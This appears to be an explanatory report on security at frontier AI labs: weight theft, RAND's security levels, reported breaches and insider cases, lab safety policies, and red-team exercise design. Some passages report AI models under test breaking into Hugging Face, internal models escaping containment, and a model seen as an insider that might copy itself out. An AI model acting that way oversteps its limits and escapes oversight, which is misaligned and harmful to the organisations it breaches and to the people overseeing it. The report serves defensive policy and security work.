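# Cybersecurity practice at frontier AI labs: testing infrastructure, reporting breaches and notifying governments

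## What frontier labs have to secure, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best-known examples. Like a bank or a software firm, a lab has to protect its code, passwords, customer records and staff email. It also has to protect its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are stored in very large files. Together the weights make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them can run it. A lab's training infrastructure consists of the clusters, storage, code, credentials and networks it uses to train and store its models. Criminals, competitors and foreign states all have reasons to want access to it.

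### What a lab stands to lose

RAND, a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why the weights are the first thing to protect. Training a model takes chips, data and research, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this. They only have to work out the model's architecture (the structure it had before training), which the weights themselves may reveal, and pay for the computing power to run it. At 2024 prices, that computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

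A lab whose model is stolen loses its investment and part of its lead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the lab's home country could lose what may be years of technological advantage over a rival state. The public loses protection against misuse. A lab that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them, but nobody can do either with a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares a stolen copy to a model whose weights anyone can download, except that closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or customers to worry about.

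According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, though RAND counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The public record may be incomplete, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

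An intruder could also alter the weights instead of stealing them, or tamper with the training run that produces them. A run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so repeating it would be expensive for a lab that notices the tampering. If the lab doesn't notice, everybody who relies on the model bears the consequences. RAND called the integrity of models important but left it out of a study that covers only theft and copying. Intruders can also hijack a lab's computers for their processing power. The business outlet Inc. Russia reported that in October 2026 intruders ran an unauthorised workload on the development systems of Fireworks AI, a company that gives developers access to open models, and that more customer data leaked as a result.

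Code and research secrets are harder to value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method lets the thief build successive generations of better models, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a lab that loses its methods can lose years of lead. Methods also leak more easily than weights. Weights are stored on servers in files that run to terabytes, but someone could reveal an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

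Labs also have to secure the weights of models they have trained but not released, which are often their most capable. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger to the United States is the theft of these models, because a stolen one could strengthen China's military and economy. Unauthorised use is a concern even if nothing is stolen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that an internal model gives a malicious employee a powerful tool as well as something valuable to steal.

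Labs test these models in evaluation environments, which are isolated computers where staff measure what a model can do. Someone who tampered with an environment could make a dangerous model look harmless, and the lab might then release it. A failure of the isolation can also harm people outside the lab. According to Inc. Russia, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the escape of its AI agents from test environments, citing at least 80 incidents, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

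Like other companies, labs also have to secure the data they hold on customers and staff. After the Fireworks breach, Uber began notifying almost 150,000 drivers about the theft of personal details, including addresses and driving-licence numbers, according to Inc. Russia. Attackers can also use staff records to work out whom to bribe, impersonate or recruit.

### Where breaches come from

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Few attackers can carry out all of them, so RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank a lab by the strongest attacker it could withstand.

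Outsiders have gained access to OpenAI's internal systems at least twice, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation syndicated by NDTV. In 2023 someone broke in and took details about GPT-4; the company said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to all staff. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, with the help of an Anthropic model, entered the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and some internal systems. These included the shared repository where, according to people familiar with the company, OpenAI stored most of its code. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under stricter controls.

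Insiders already have access that outsiders would first need to gain. RAND's experts disagreed on many points, especially what the most capable states can do, but they agreed that insiders are a significant risk. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, NDTV reported. Police had arrested Ding in 2024 over the theft of AI secrets. Prosecutors said at the time that Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files over roughly a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The files included material on the data centres where Google trains its models.

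A more recent case has yet to come to trial. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room, and the FBI later arrested one of the company's engineers. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. But the room was regularly used to discuss research and product plans, the kind of secret that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider hardest to contain. The recorder had been there for about two days. The time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery is called the time to detect, and it matters as much as whether the intruder got in.

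A supplier breach is an intrusion at, or through, a company whose software or services the lab uses. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral reached Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems through third-party business software. Its AI agents got in in less than 12 hours, after its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said that Cathedral did not access weights or source code, that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral claims it reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models.

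These chains can be long. The intruders at Fireworks came in through its cloud provider, and customers of Fireworks then had to warn customers of their own. A simplified drawing of a frontier lab's arrangements shows the same dependence:

```
CLOUD PROVIDER
data centres, machines, storage, networks
        |
        |  rents computing power to
        v
FRONTIER LAB
weights, training runs, code, unreleased models
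        |
        |-- gives accounts and data to -->  CONTRACTORS AND SOFTWARE FIRMS
        |                                   staff records, messages, sales files
        |
        '-- gives model access to ------->  TESTING PARTNERS


evaluation environments
```

An intruder in any of these places may be able to reach others connected to it, so a lab that tests only the machines it owns leaves some possible routes of attack untested. Different labs also share some of these connections. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three labs involved the same testing company.

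Since 2026, labs have had to count their own models among the possible intruders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, describes a model at work inside a company as a possible insider threat that might try to copy itself out. In the known cases, models instead broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes at both labs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as one reason for urgent work on monitoring and containment throughout training. After a breach like this, the lab whose model broke in has more to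 explain than the victim does.

### What each kind of test can answer

Labs use the word "red-teaming" for two jobs. Model red-teaming means probing a model's behaviour, for instance with prompts that might elicit harmful answers. An infrastructure red-team exercise is an authorised, simulated attack on the lab's systems, staff or premises, with a set objective. A lab could test its model's answers extensively and still not know whether one stolen password would give an attacker access to the weights. Anthropic's bug bounty separates the two jobs, according to TechRadar, with one part for technical flaws in the company's systems and an invitation-only part that rewards people who find universal jailbreaks, which are general ways past the safety protections of its model, Claude.

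Infrastructure tests differ in what they can show. A vulnerability scan automatically checks the machines it covers for weaknesses on a known list. A penetration test shows what skilled people can exploit in one named system in a limited time. The defenders usually know about it in advance, so it is weak evidence of whether they would notice a real attack. A lab needs a red-team exercise to find that out. This tests whether an attacker with a particular goal can reach it by any permitted route, and how soon the defenders spot and stop the attempt.

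A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses under published rules. It can reveal weaknesses in the places outsiders choose to look, but it offers no assurance about the rest. A lab also can't count on outsiders to follow the rules. Cathedral submitted its findings through Anthropic's bounty, and Anthropic accused it of failing to disclose the full extent of what it had done. A compliance audit checks whether a company has the controls that a written standard requires and can produce evidence of them. If the standard was designed with ordinary criminals in mind, passing the audit doesn't show how the lab would fare against a foreign intelligence service.

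Suppose a former contractor's account still has access to a storage server. A scan may miss the problem because the server's software is up to date and the password is valid. A penetration test might find it, but only if it covered that server. An auditor could see a sound policy on closing old accounts, check a sample that doesn't include this one, and pass the lab. A red team might use the account to reach the files, and the lab would also learn whether anyone noticed.

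### Sharing, reporting and responding

When a real intruder gets in, the lab has to notify people and limit the damage, and the terms for these tasks are also muddled. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes them most clearly. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

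| Activity | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, usually ahead of any particular event | Several ways, among companies, researchers and governments | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After a qualifying event, within a set period | One way, typically from company to authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

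When an intruder reaches a lab's internal messages, the security team responds by closing the account and tracing what the intruder copied. If the event meets a legal definition, the lab reports it by sending a formal notice to the authority named in the law. The lab may also share information by passing the intruder's traces to other labs so that they can check their own systems. These traces are threat intelligence, which means information about attackers and their methods.

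Doing one of these does not satisfy the others. For example, a lab that warns its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum has not thereby notified any government. The Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, but the Forum stated in slides at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

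The Frontier Model Forum's brief also argues that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, better than formal reporting does. It says broad reporting duties would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from talking candidly. Those are real drawbacks, but the Forum's members would themselves be subject to such duties, and an authority that hears only about disasters would learn of problems only after they had caused harm.

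Three practical questions follow. How much testing is enough for a lab whose attackers may include a foreign state? Which breaches must it report, to whom and by when? And what do the labs do now, as far as outsiders can tell?

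## Choosing the attacker a lab must withstand

A lab has to decide which attackers it means to keep out before it can call its tests adequate. If a red team with no inside help spends two weeks trying to reach the lab's weights and fails, the lab has learned something about criminals who work that way, but very little about an intelligence service that can spend a year trying and pay one of the lab's employees. The choice of attackers is partly a decision about money and convenience, because the controls that stop a state also slow down research.

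### RAND's five classes of attacker

Labs and researchers still discuss this choice in terms of a scale RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, staff of frontier labs and experts on insider threats. They sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Attackers in each class can do everything those in the class below can. The researchers then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 methods of theft would be for each class against an ordinary technology company. They assigned a defence against a method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method.

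| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources for one operation | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who try everyone at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
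| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million, plus attack infrastructure or inside access | Tightly restricted access to weights, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
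| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The controls accumulate, so a lab at SL4 also needs everything in the rows above. At this level, RAND advises labs not to trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may mean changing how they set up their data centres. Confidential computing, one of the SL4 controls, keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it.

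Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. A lab that plans only for criminals and disgruntled employees may have no defence against those eight. Planning for SL2 leaves a bigger gap, because the scale doesn't cover insiders until SL3, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a lab at SL2.

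A lab also cannot make up for a weakness in one place with extra strength in another. If someone has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal that copy and ignore the well-protected one.

The feasibility scores also describe a single operation, but a valuable target can expect many. For illustration, if each of 20 independent attempts had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Repeated attempts matter most at the fourth level, because RAND's definition of it includes countries that can run more than 100 such operations a year.

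RAND made a weaker claim for SL5, the top of its scale, than for the lower levels. It defined SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

### Problems with the scale

RAND offered its lists of controls as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that a lab could not secure its weights unless it reduced the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A lab's claim to meet SL4 is therefore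 much less settled than a claim to meet SL2.

A state that already knows of a flaw in a popular web browser can use it again for far less than it first cost to find or buy. A security team can therefore also easily underestimate a state if it works out that such a flaw costs $500,000 and concludes that few attackers would spend that much to attack the lab.

A more basic limitation is that RAND designed the scale around one event, the copying of weights. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give US labs the option of SL5 security. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) listed other dangers to plan for besides theft of the weights: leaked research secrets, sabotage and the lab's own models.

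Thiergart argued that the risk of sabotage makes security important even if China catches up and publishes its own models' weights, a scenario often given as a reason to worry less about security. When two countries are nearly level, she said, each has less reason to steal from the other but more reason to set it back. If AI systems are by then doing much of the research, a lab that loses a few weeks might never make up the lost time. Her argument depends on AI research accelerating very sharply, and she conceded that nobody knows how long a delay would be decisive. Still, a lab could meet every requirement for protecting its weights from theft and remain vulnerable to sabotage.

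AI may also be making the attacker classes out of date. RAND classed attackers largely by how many skilled people they had and for how long, and AI can replace some of that labour. Thiergart pointed out that in May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. After Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems, an unnamed US official suggested that China might not be far behind, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which relayed a Washington Post report. Cathedral did not reach any model weights, so the case provides little evidence about SL3 or SL4. But a lab that decided in 2024 which attacker it must withstand should check whether a smaller group could now do what that attacker could do then.

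Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting securely to SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some labs were still much lower. This was her own impression, since the labs did not publish their levels.

### What the labs promise

Labs set out their security targets in frontier safety policies, which link what a model can do to the precautions it requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, found that 12 companies had such policies in December 2025. All except the South Korean company Naver included measures to protect model weights. The policies differed considerably in how clearly they named an attacker. The table shows five of them as of December 2025.

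| Lab and policy | Attackers it planned to stop | Attackers it left out | Conditions for halting development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (ASL-3 standard) | Criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state campaigns | States that target the company specifically; sophisticated or state-recruited insiders | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No class named; controls depend on the model's capabilities | Unstated | Yes |
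| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Follows RAND's levels: SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, up to SL4 for automating AI research | Top-priority state operations; where the target is SL2, insiders too | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | No class named; general protection against hacking and theft | Unstated; at the highest risk level, protection only as far as feasible and commercially practicable | Yes |
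| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Motivated attackers without state backing | States | No, only for halting deployment |

Anthropic was the most explicit about which attackers it excluded. The company applies its ASL-3 safeguards once a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that a state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from that help, so it did not need to design the standard around such a state.

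That reasoning is sound for weapons, but a state might want the model for its economy, its army or its own AI research. If the state failed to keep the stolen copy safe, criminals could obtain the model without breaking into Anthropic. The reasoning also fails at Anthropic's next threshold, which METR quotes, for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Such a state would have a reason to steal the model for weapons, the motive that Anthropic had discounted.

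Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge would have mattered most in a close race, when a lab is most tempted to postpone expensive security work.

OpenAI ties its requirements to two levels of capability. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" while it develops such a model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases one. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan a release. But an outsider can't tell from the phrase "appropriate security controls" whether OpenAI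 is preparing for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI had to apply the stricter rule in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

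Google DeepMind's approach is easier to check because the RAND levels it uses come with published lists of controls. But the company presented the levels as recommendations for the whole field and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other developers did. xAI's promise was clear and modest. Meta's promise would let it argue after a theft that the protection needed to prevent it had not been commercially practicable.

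The labs began publishing these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 has made them partly binding by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A lab that ignores its stated security target may therefore be breaking the law. The law does not specify which attackers a lab must withstand, so a company can set a low target from the start, or lower it later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

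The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, somewhat limits a lab's freedom to choose which attackers it must withstand. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter has to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal has to cover outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. Unlike RAND's SL2, the goal can't leave out the company's own staff. A signatory can still argue that it doesn't expect a particular state to attack. xAI signed the chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code.

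### The recorder at OpenAI

The criminal case over the hidden recorder at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell what kind of attacker a lab has faced. OpenAI found the device on 30 September 2026 and then put a camera in the conference room. The FBI says the camera filmed an engineer coming in and checking behind the television where the device had been hidden, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story. Existing cameras had recorded him near the room, which he was not authorised to use, about six times in September. OpenAI said its own models helped it work out where the device came from. It dismissed the engineer and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

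He has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not allege spying. But when prosecutors opposed bail that month, they told the court that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They said he might have meant to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

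By late November the espionage theory looked weaker. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, and on 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer.

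The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release because they still thought he might flee. At least one of the recordings captured representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). He had allegedly used AI to transcribe some of the recordings and filed the transcripts by date and content. The court set a hearing on the request for 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

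For now, the case is weak evidence that states are bugging AI labs, but better evidence of what an employee might do alone. OpenAI said he had planted the device only a few days before the company identified him. If prosecutors are right that dozens of meetings were recorded, the recording probably lasted longer than that one device was in place.

On RAND's scale, an employee acting for himself belongs in the third class, with criminal syndicates, while one working for a state would be part of a fourth- or fifth-class operation. Anthropic's 2025 standard drew a similar line, covering ordinary insiders but not those recruited by a state. But the lab has to find the same recorder in either case, and eight weeks after the discovery, prosecutors with search powers still could not say whom, if anyone, the engineer had been working for. A lab testing its offices would do better to start from what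 an employee can reach, without assuming a motive.

RAND's SL3 requires routine sweeps for hidden devices, and its SL4 bans unauthorised devices. But RAND lists the sweeps among the protections for weights, and an executive conference room holds no weights. A lab could therefore follow the list exactly and still miss a device recording the meetings in which its staff discuss how to build the next model.

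### Can a private company reach SL5?

In 2024 RAND did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products then on sale and the industry's usual methods. Some of the equipment SL5 calls for did not exist, although RAND avoided controls that would depend on new scientific research. It expected that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to meet all of SL5's requirements.

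Thiergart agrees that a lab can't reach SL5 alone and thinks it needs the labs, the large cloud companies and the US government to work together, though a company could reach SL4 without that sort of coordination. In May 2025 the Task Force aimed to make SL5 available to US labs within three years. Thiergart thought the infrastructure had to be ready in one to two years, and that the work had started about three years late.

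Part of the dispute is about how such security would affect research. At SL5, a lab keeps its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when serving the model to customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised. If a critical service fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if customers have to wait. RAND's experts argued most about measures like these, which reduce productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits varied widely.

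Thiergart thinks that labs would be wrong to copy the methods of secret government programmes. Those programmes divide information among small groups, which she expects would slow AI research prohibitively. They rely on citizens with security clearances, but many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and the clearance process takes too long. They can also put staff and machines together on a remote site, and few AI engineers want to move to one. She would instead adapt what governments already know and design new ways of vetting people, so that labs could keep foreign staff who pass. Her judgments draw on her work with the labs' security staff, but she did not give measurements of how much research time any of these measures would take up.

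The charges at OpenAI will probably strengthen calls for tighter vetting. But Linwei Ding's convictions and the OpenAI case both concern people who already worked inside the companies, and a check at hiring can't reveal what an employee will decide to do a year later. Limiting what each person can access would help regardless of nationality or motive.

Better technology could make those limits easier to work under. Most people who use a model at work need its answers and never need to copy its weights. RAND therefore recommended developing AI hardware that works like the hardware security modules banks and others use to hold cryptographic keys. These modules use a key on request but never release it. With a similar device for weights, a researcher could run experiments on a model without being able to take its weights. This would not solve the hardest case, the service that millions of customers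 use over the internet. RAND exempted that service from full isolation, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could run models for users at all under SL5.

Thiergart suggested that the state provide funding, have its intelligence agencies test labs' defences by attacking them, and reward labs that reach a given security level with, for example, cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. The testing may be the hardest of these contributions to replace, because intelligence agencies know better than any private tester what a top-priority operation looks like. But it would also show the government where a lab is weak. RAND warned that labs will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets, and a lab in such a country might reasonably hesitate to let them test its defences.

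A lab can begin before it has resolved all this. Thiergart argued that even incomplete progress would make an attack much more expensive. RAND generally advised organisations to get one security level working well before paying for the next, but said that those that must move up several levels within a few years should start immediately on whatever takes longest. For a lab that expects a state to target its next model, that includes the design of data centres it already plans to build.

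## How to run a red-team exercise on training infrastructure

There seems to be no published standard for red-teaming a frontier lab's training infrastructure. Banks have had one for their own systems since 2014, when the Bank of England started its CBEST scheme. The European Central Bank publishes a framework called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming) for national authorities to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for major financial firms, such as the biggest banks and leading stock exchanges, unless the authorities exempt a particular firm. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), closely follow the TIBER-EU method.

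These schemes mostly cover how to manage a test: who knows about it, who approves it and who can stop it. A lab can borrow much of this. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is open to firms in any sector, though the ECB designed it for firms that matter to the wider economy and already run their IT well. It has no pass mark. All three schemes test live systems without telling the defenders, and base the attack on research into who might target that firm.

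| Stage | TIBER-EU and DORA | CBEST (indicative) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation: team, scope, contracts | Up to 6 months | About 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | Part of the neighbouring stages |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, with planning and review |
| Test reports and joint replay | Up to 10 weeks | Part of the neighbouring stages |
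| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after the authority has checked the test reports | About 4 weeks |

A TIBER-EU test would take more than a year if the firm used all the time allowed, though the attack itself might last only 12 weeks. CBEST's stages add up to about eight months, but the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average at 9 to 12 months. Hiring the testers often causes delays.

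The ECB expects a firm to run a full red-team exercise about once every three years because of the cost. Under its supervisory guide (ECB, 2025), the ECB may change the frequency that DORA sets. Three years is probably too long for a lab, which may by then be training a much more valuable model in a data centre that didn't exist at the last test. A lab would do better to tie a full exercise to events such as a new cluster or a higher security target, and run smaller tests in between. UK regulators can already ask for a CBEST test after an incident.

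### Who knows, and who attacks

The exercise starts with a control team, the few employees who know about it and run it. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends keeping the team as small as possible, usually with only one expert for each system under test. The team should include people at the top of the incident-reporting chain, so that if the defenders notice something and are about to call the police, the alert reaches someone who knows it is a drill. Everyone who knows about the test refers to it by a code name.

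At a lab, the control team would need a senior security manager, a lawyer and someone authorized to pause a training run. Everyone else who defends the systems, including staff at suppliers, belongs to the blue team and learns of the exercise only when it ends.

A lab could instead announce the exercise to its defenders, which is cheaper and safer and lets them fix problems as they watch. This may be better for a lab that has just set up its monitoring and already knows it would miss most attacks. But an announced test can't show how long the defenders would take to notice a real attack.

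Keeping the test secret from defenders can also cause harm. The European Commission tells firms to plan for damage by defenders who think the attack is real and shut down something important. In a lab, defenders might also suspect a colleague whose account the testers are using. The control team should be ready to clear that person immediately, even if that reveals the test.

Someone also has to check that the lab is testing itself honestly. In finance, a test manager from the authority does this, and can refuse to recognise a test if the firm breaks the rules. Testers in a CBEST exercise must tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has left weak systems out of the scope, tipped off the defenders or pressed for a favourable report. A lab that runs an exercise voluntarily has no regulator to do this, but it could give the role to an outside assessor and let the testers contact the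 board directly.

Choosing between in-house and outside testers is harder for a lab than for a bank. An in-house team knows the systems and can start sooner, and the lab doesn't have to show outsiders a possible route to its weights. But employees also know which alarms exist, may no longer notice oddities that an outsider would question, and may find it awkward to embarrass colleagues.

TIBER-EU always requires an outside firm for the threat intelligence, and it allows in-house testers only in exceptional cases. DORA requires outside testers for at least every third test, counts a mixed team as in-house, and bars the most significant banks from using their own staff as testers. The ECB recommends that a firm using its own testers at least bring in an experienced outside manager to work with them. This arrangement would suit many labs, because the outside manager could challenge the team's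 assumptions without needing access to everything.

Under DORA, an outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references and insurance. These requirements don't guarantee experience with training clusters, so a lab should ask for that as well. It should also ask who else the team works for, since a firm that tests several labs' defences may hold a list of each one's weaknesses.

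AI agents could do some of the work. They can try many routes at once and repeat tests at little cost. Real attackers may use them too, as Cathedral did at Anthropic. But DORA forbids testers to enter systems outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while under test. Telling an agent to stay in scope is therefore not enough. The lab should confine it with network controls that the agent can't change, and have a person approve each move into a new system. It should also keep the agent's logs out of training data, because they describe the lab's weak points. For a first exercise, people should probably lead and use AI for the repetitive parts.

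### Threat intelligence and objectives

Once the lab has decided which class of attacker it means to withstand, the control team hires a company to study the lab as an attacker would. The company looks for information that attackers could use, such as leaked staff passwords, outdated software visible from the internet and revealing posts by employees. It also identifies which groups might attack the lab and describes their likely motives and usual methods.

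An authority can save every firm some effort by commissioning a general report on threats to the sector. UK regulators also share lessons from recent tests with the whole industry, as in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). Labs could jointly commission something similar, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum.

The researchers have a few weeks and must obey the law, while a state attacker may spend months gathering information by any means it likes. The ECB therefore advises firms to give the researchers an overview of the systems in scope and examples of recent attacks. Otherwise the exercise may mostly measure how much they can legally find out in a month.

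The head of the control team picks at least three scenarios from their proposals. Under TIBER-EU, these must cover theft of information, tampering with data and disruption of a service. One of the three may be based on an attack that nobody has yet seen. A lab could use that one to examine what its own model might do with the access it has for research work.

Each scenario needs at least one "flag", the specific thing the testers try to reach. For a lab, the flags have to prove that an attacker could have done serious damage without causing any. Three possibilities are:

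| Danger | What the testers try to do | What makes it a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Copy a harmless marker file stored beside them | The file has the same access rules and monitoring as the weights |
| Sabotage of training | Make an unapproved change to a dummy training job | The job goes through the normal approval and scheduling systems, but nobody uses its output |
| Loss of a training run | Gain the power to stop a run and delete its saved progress, and use it only on a dummy job | The permission would also have worked on a real run |

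The details in the last column matter because the marker file needs the same protection as the real weights. If engineers put it on an ordinary server for convenience, the testers could reach it without getting past any of the controls around the weights. If engineers protect it more tightly than the weights, the testers may fail to reach it, and the lab may wrongly conclude that the weights are secure.

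A test can have only a few flags, or targets, without restricting how the testers reach them. TIBER-EU suggests a maximum of about ten critical functions per test, but the testers may use the firm's entire IT infrastructure as a way in. The firm's board approves the scope. A lab that puts office systems off limits would learn little about an attack that begins with a stolen email account.

The control team also decides where the attack begins. Starting from outside tests everything, including whether staff fall for a trick and whether the testers can get in through a supplier, but it is slow, and the testers may spend all 12 weeks trying to get in. Alternatively, the lab can give them an ordinary researcher's account on the first day and see how far they get. The Bank of England found it valuable to simulate malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers, because firms' defences may be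 weaker inside the network than at its edge.

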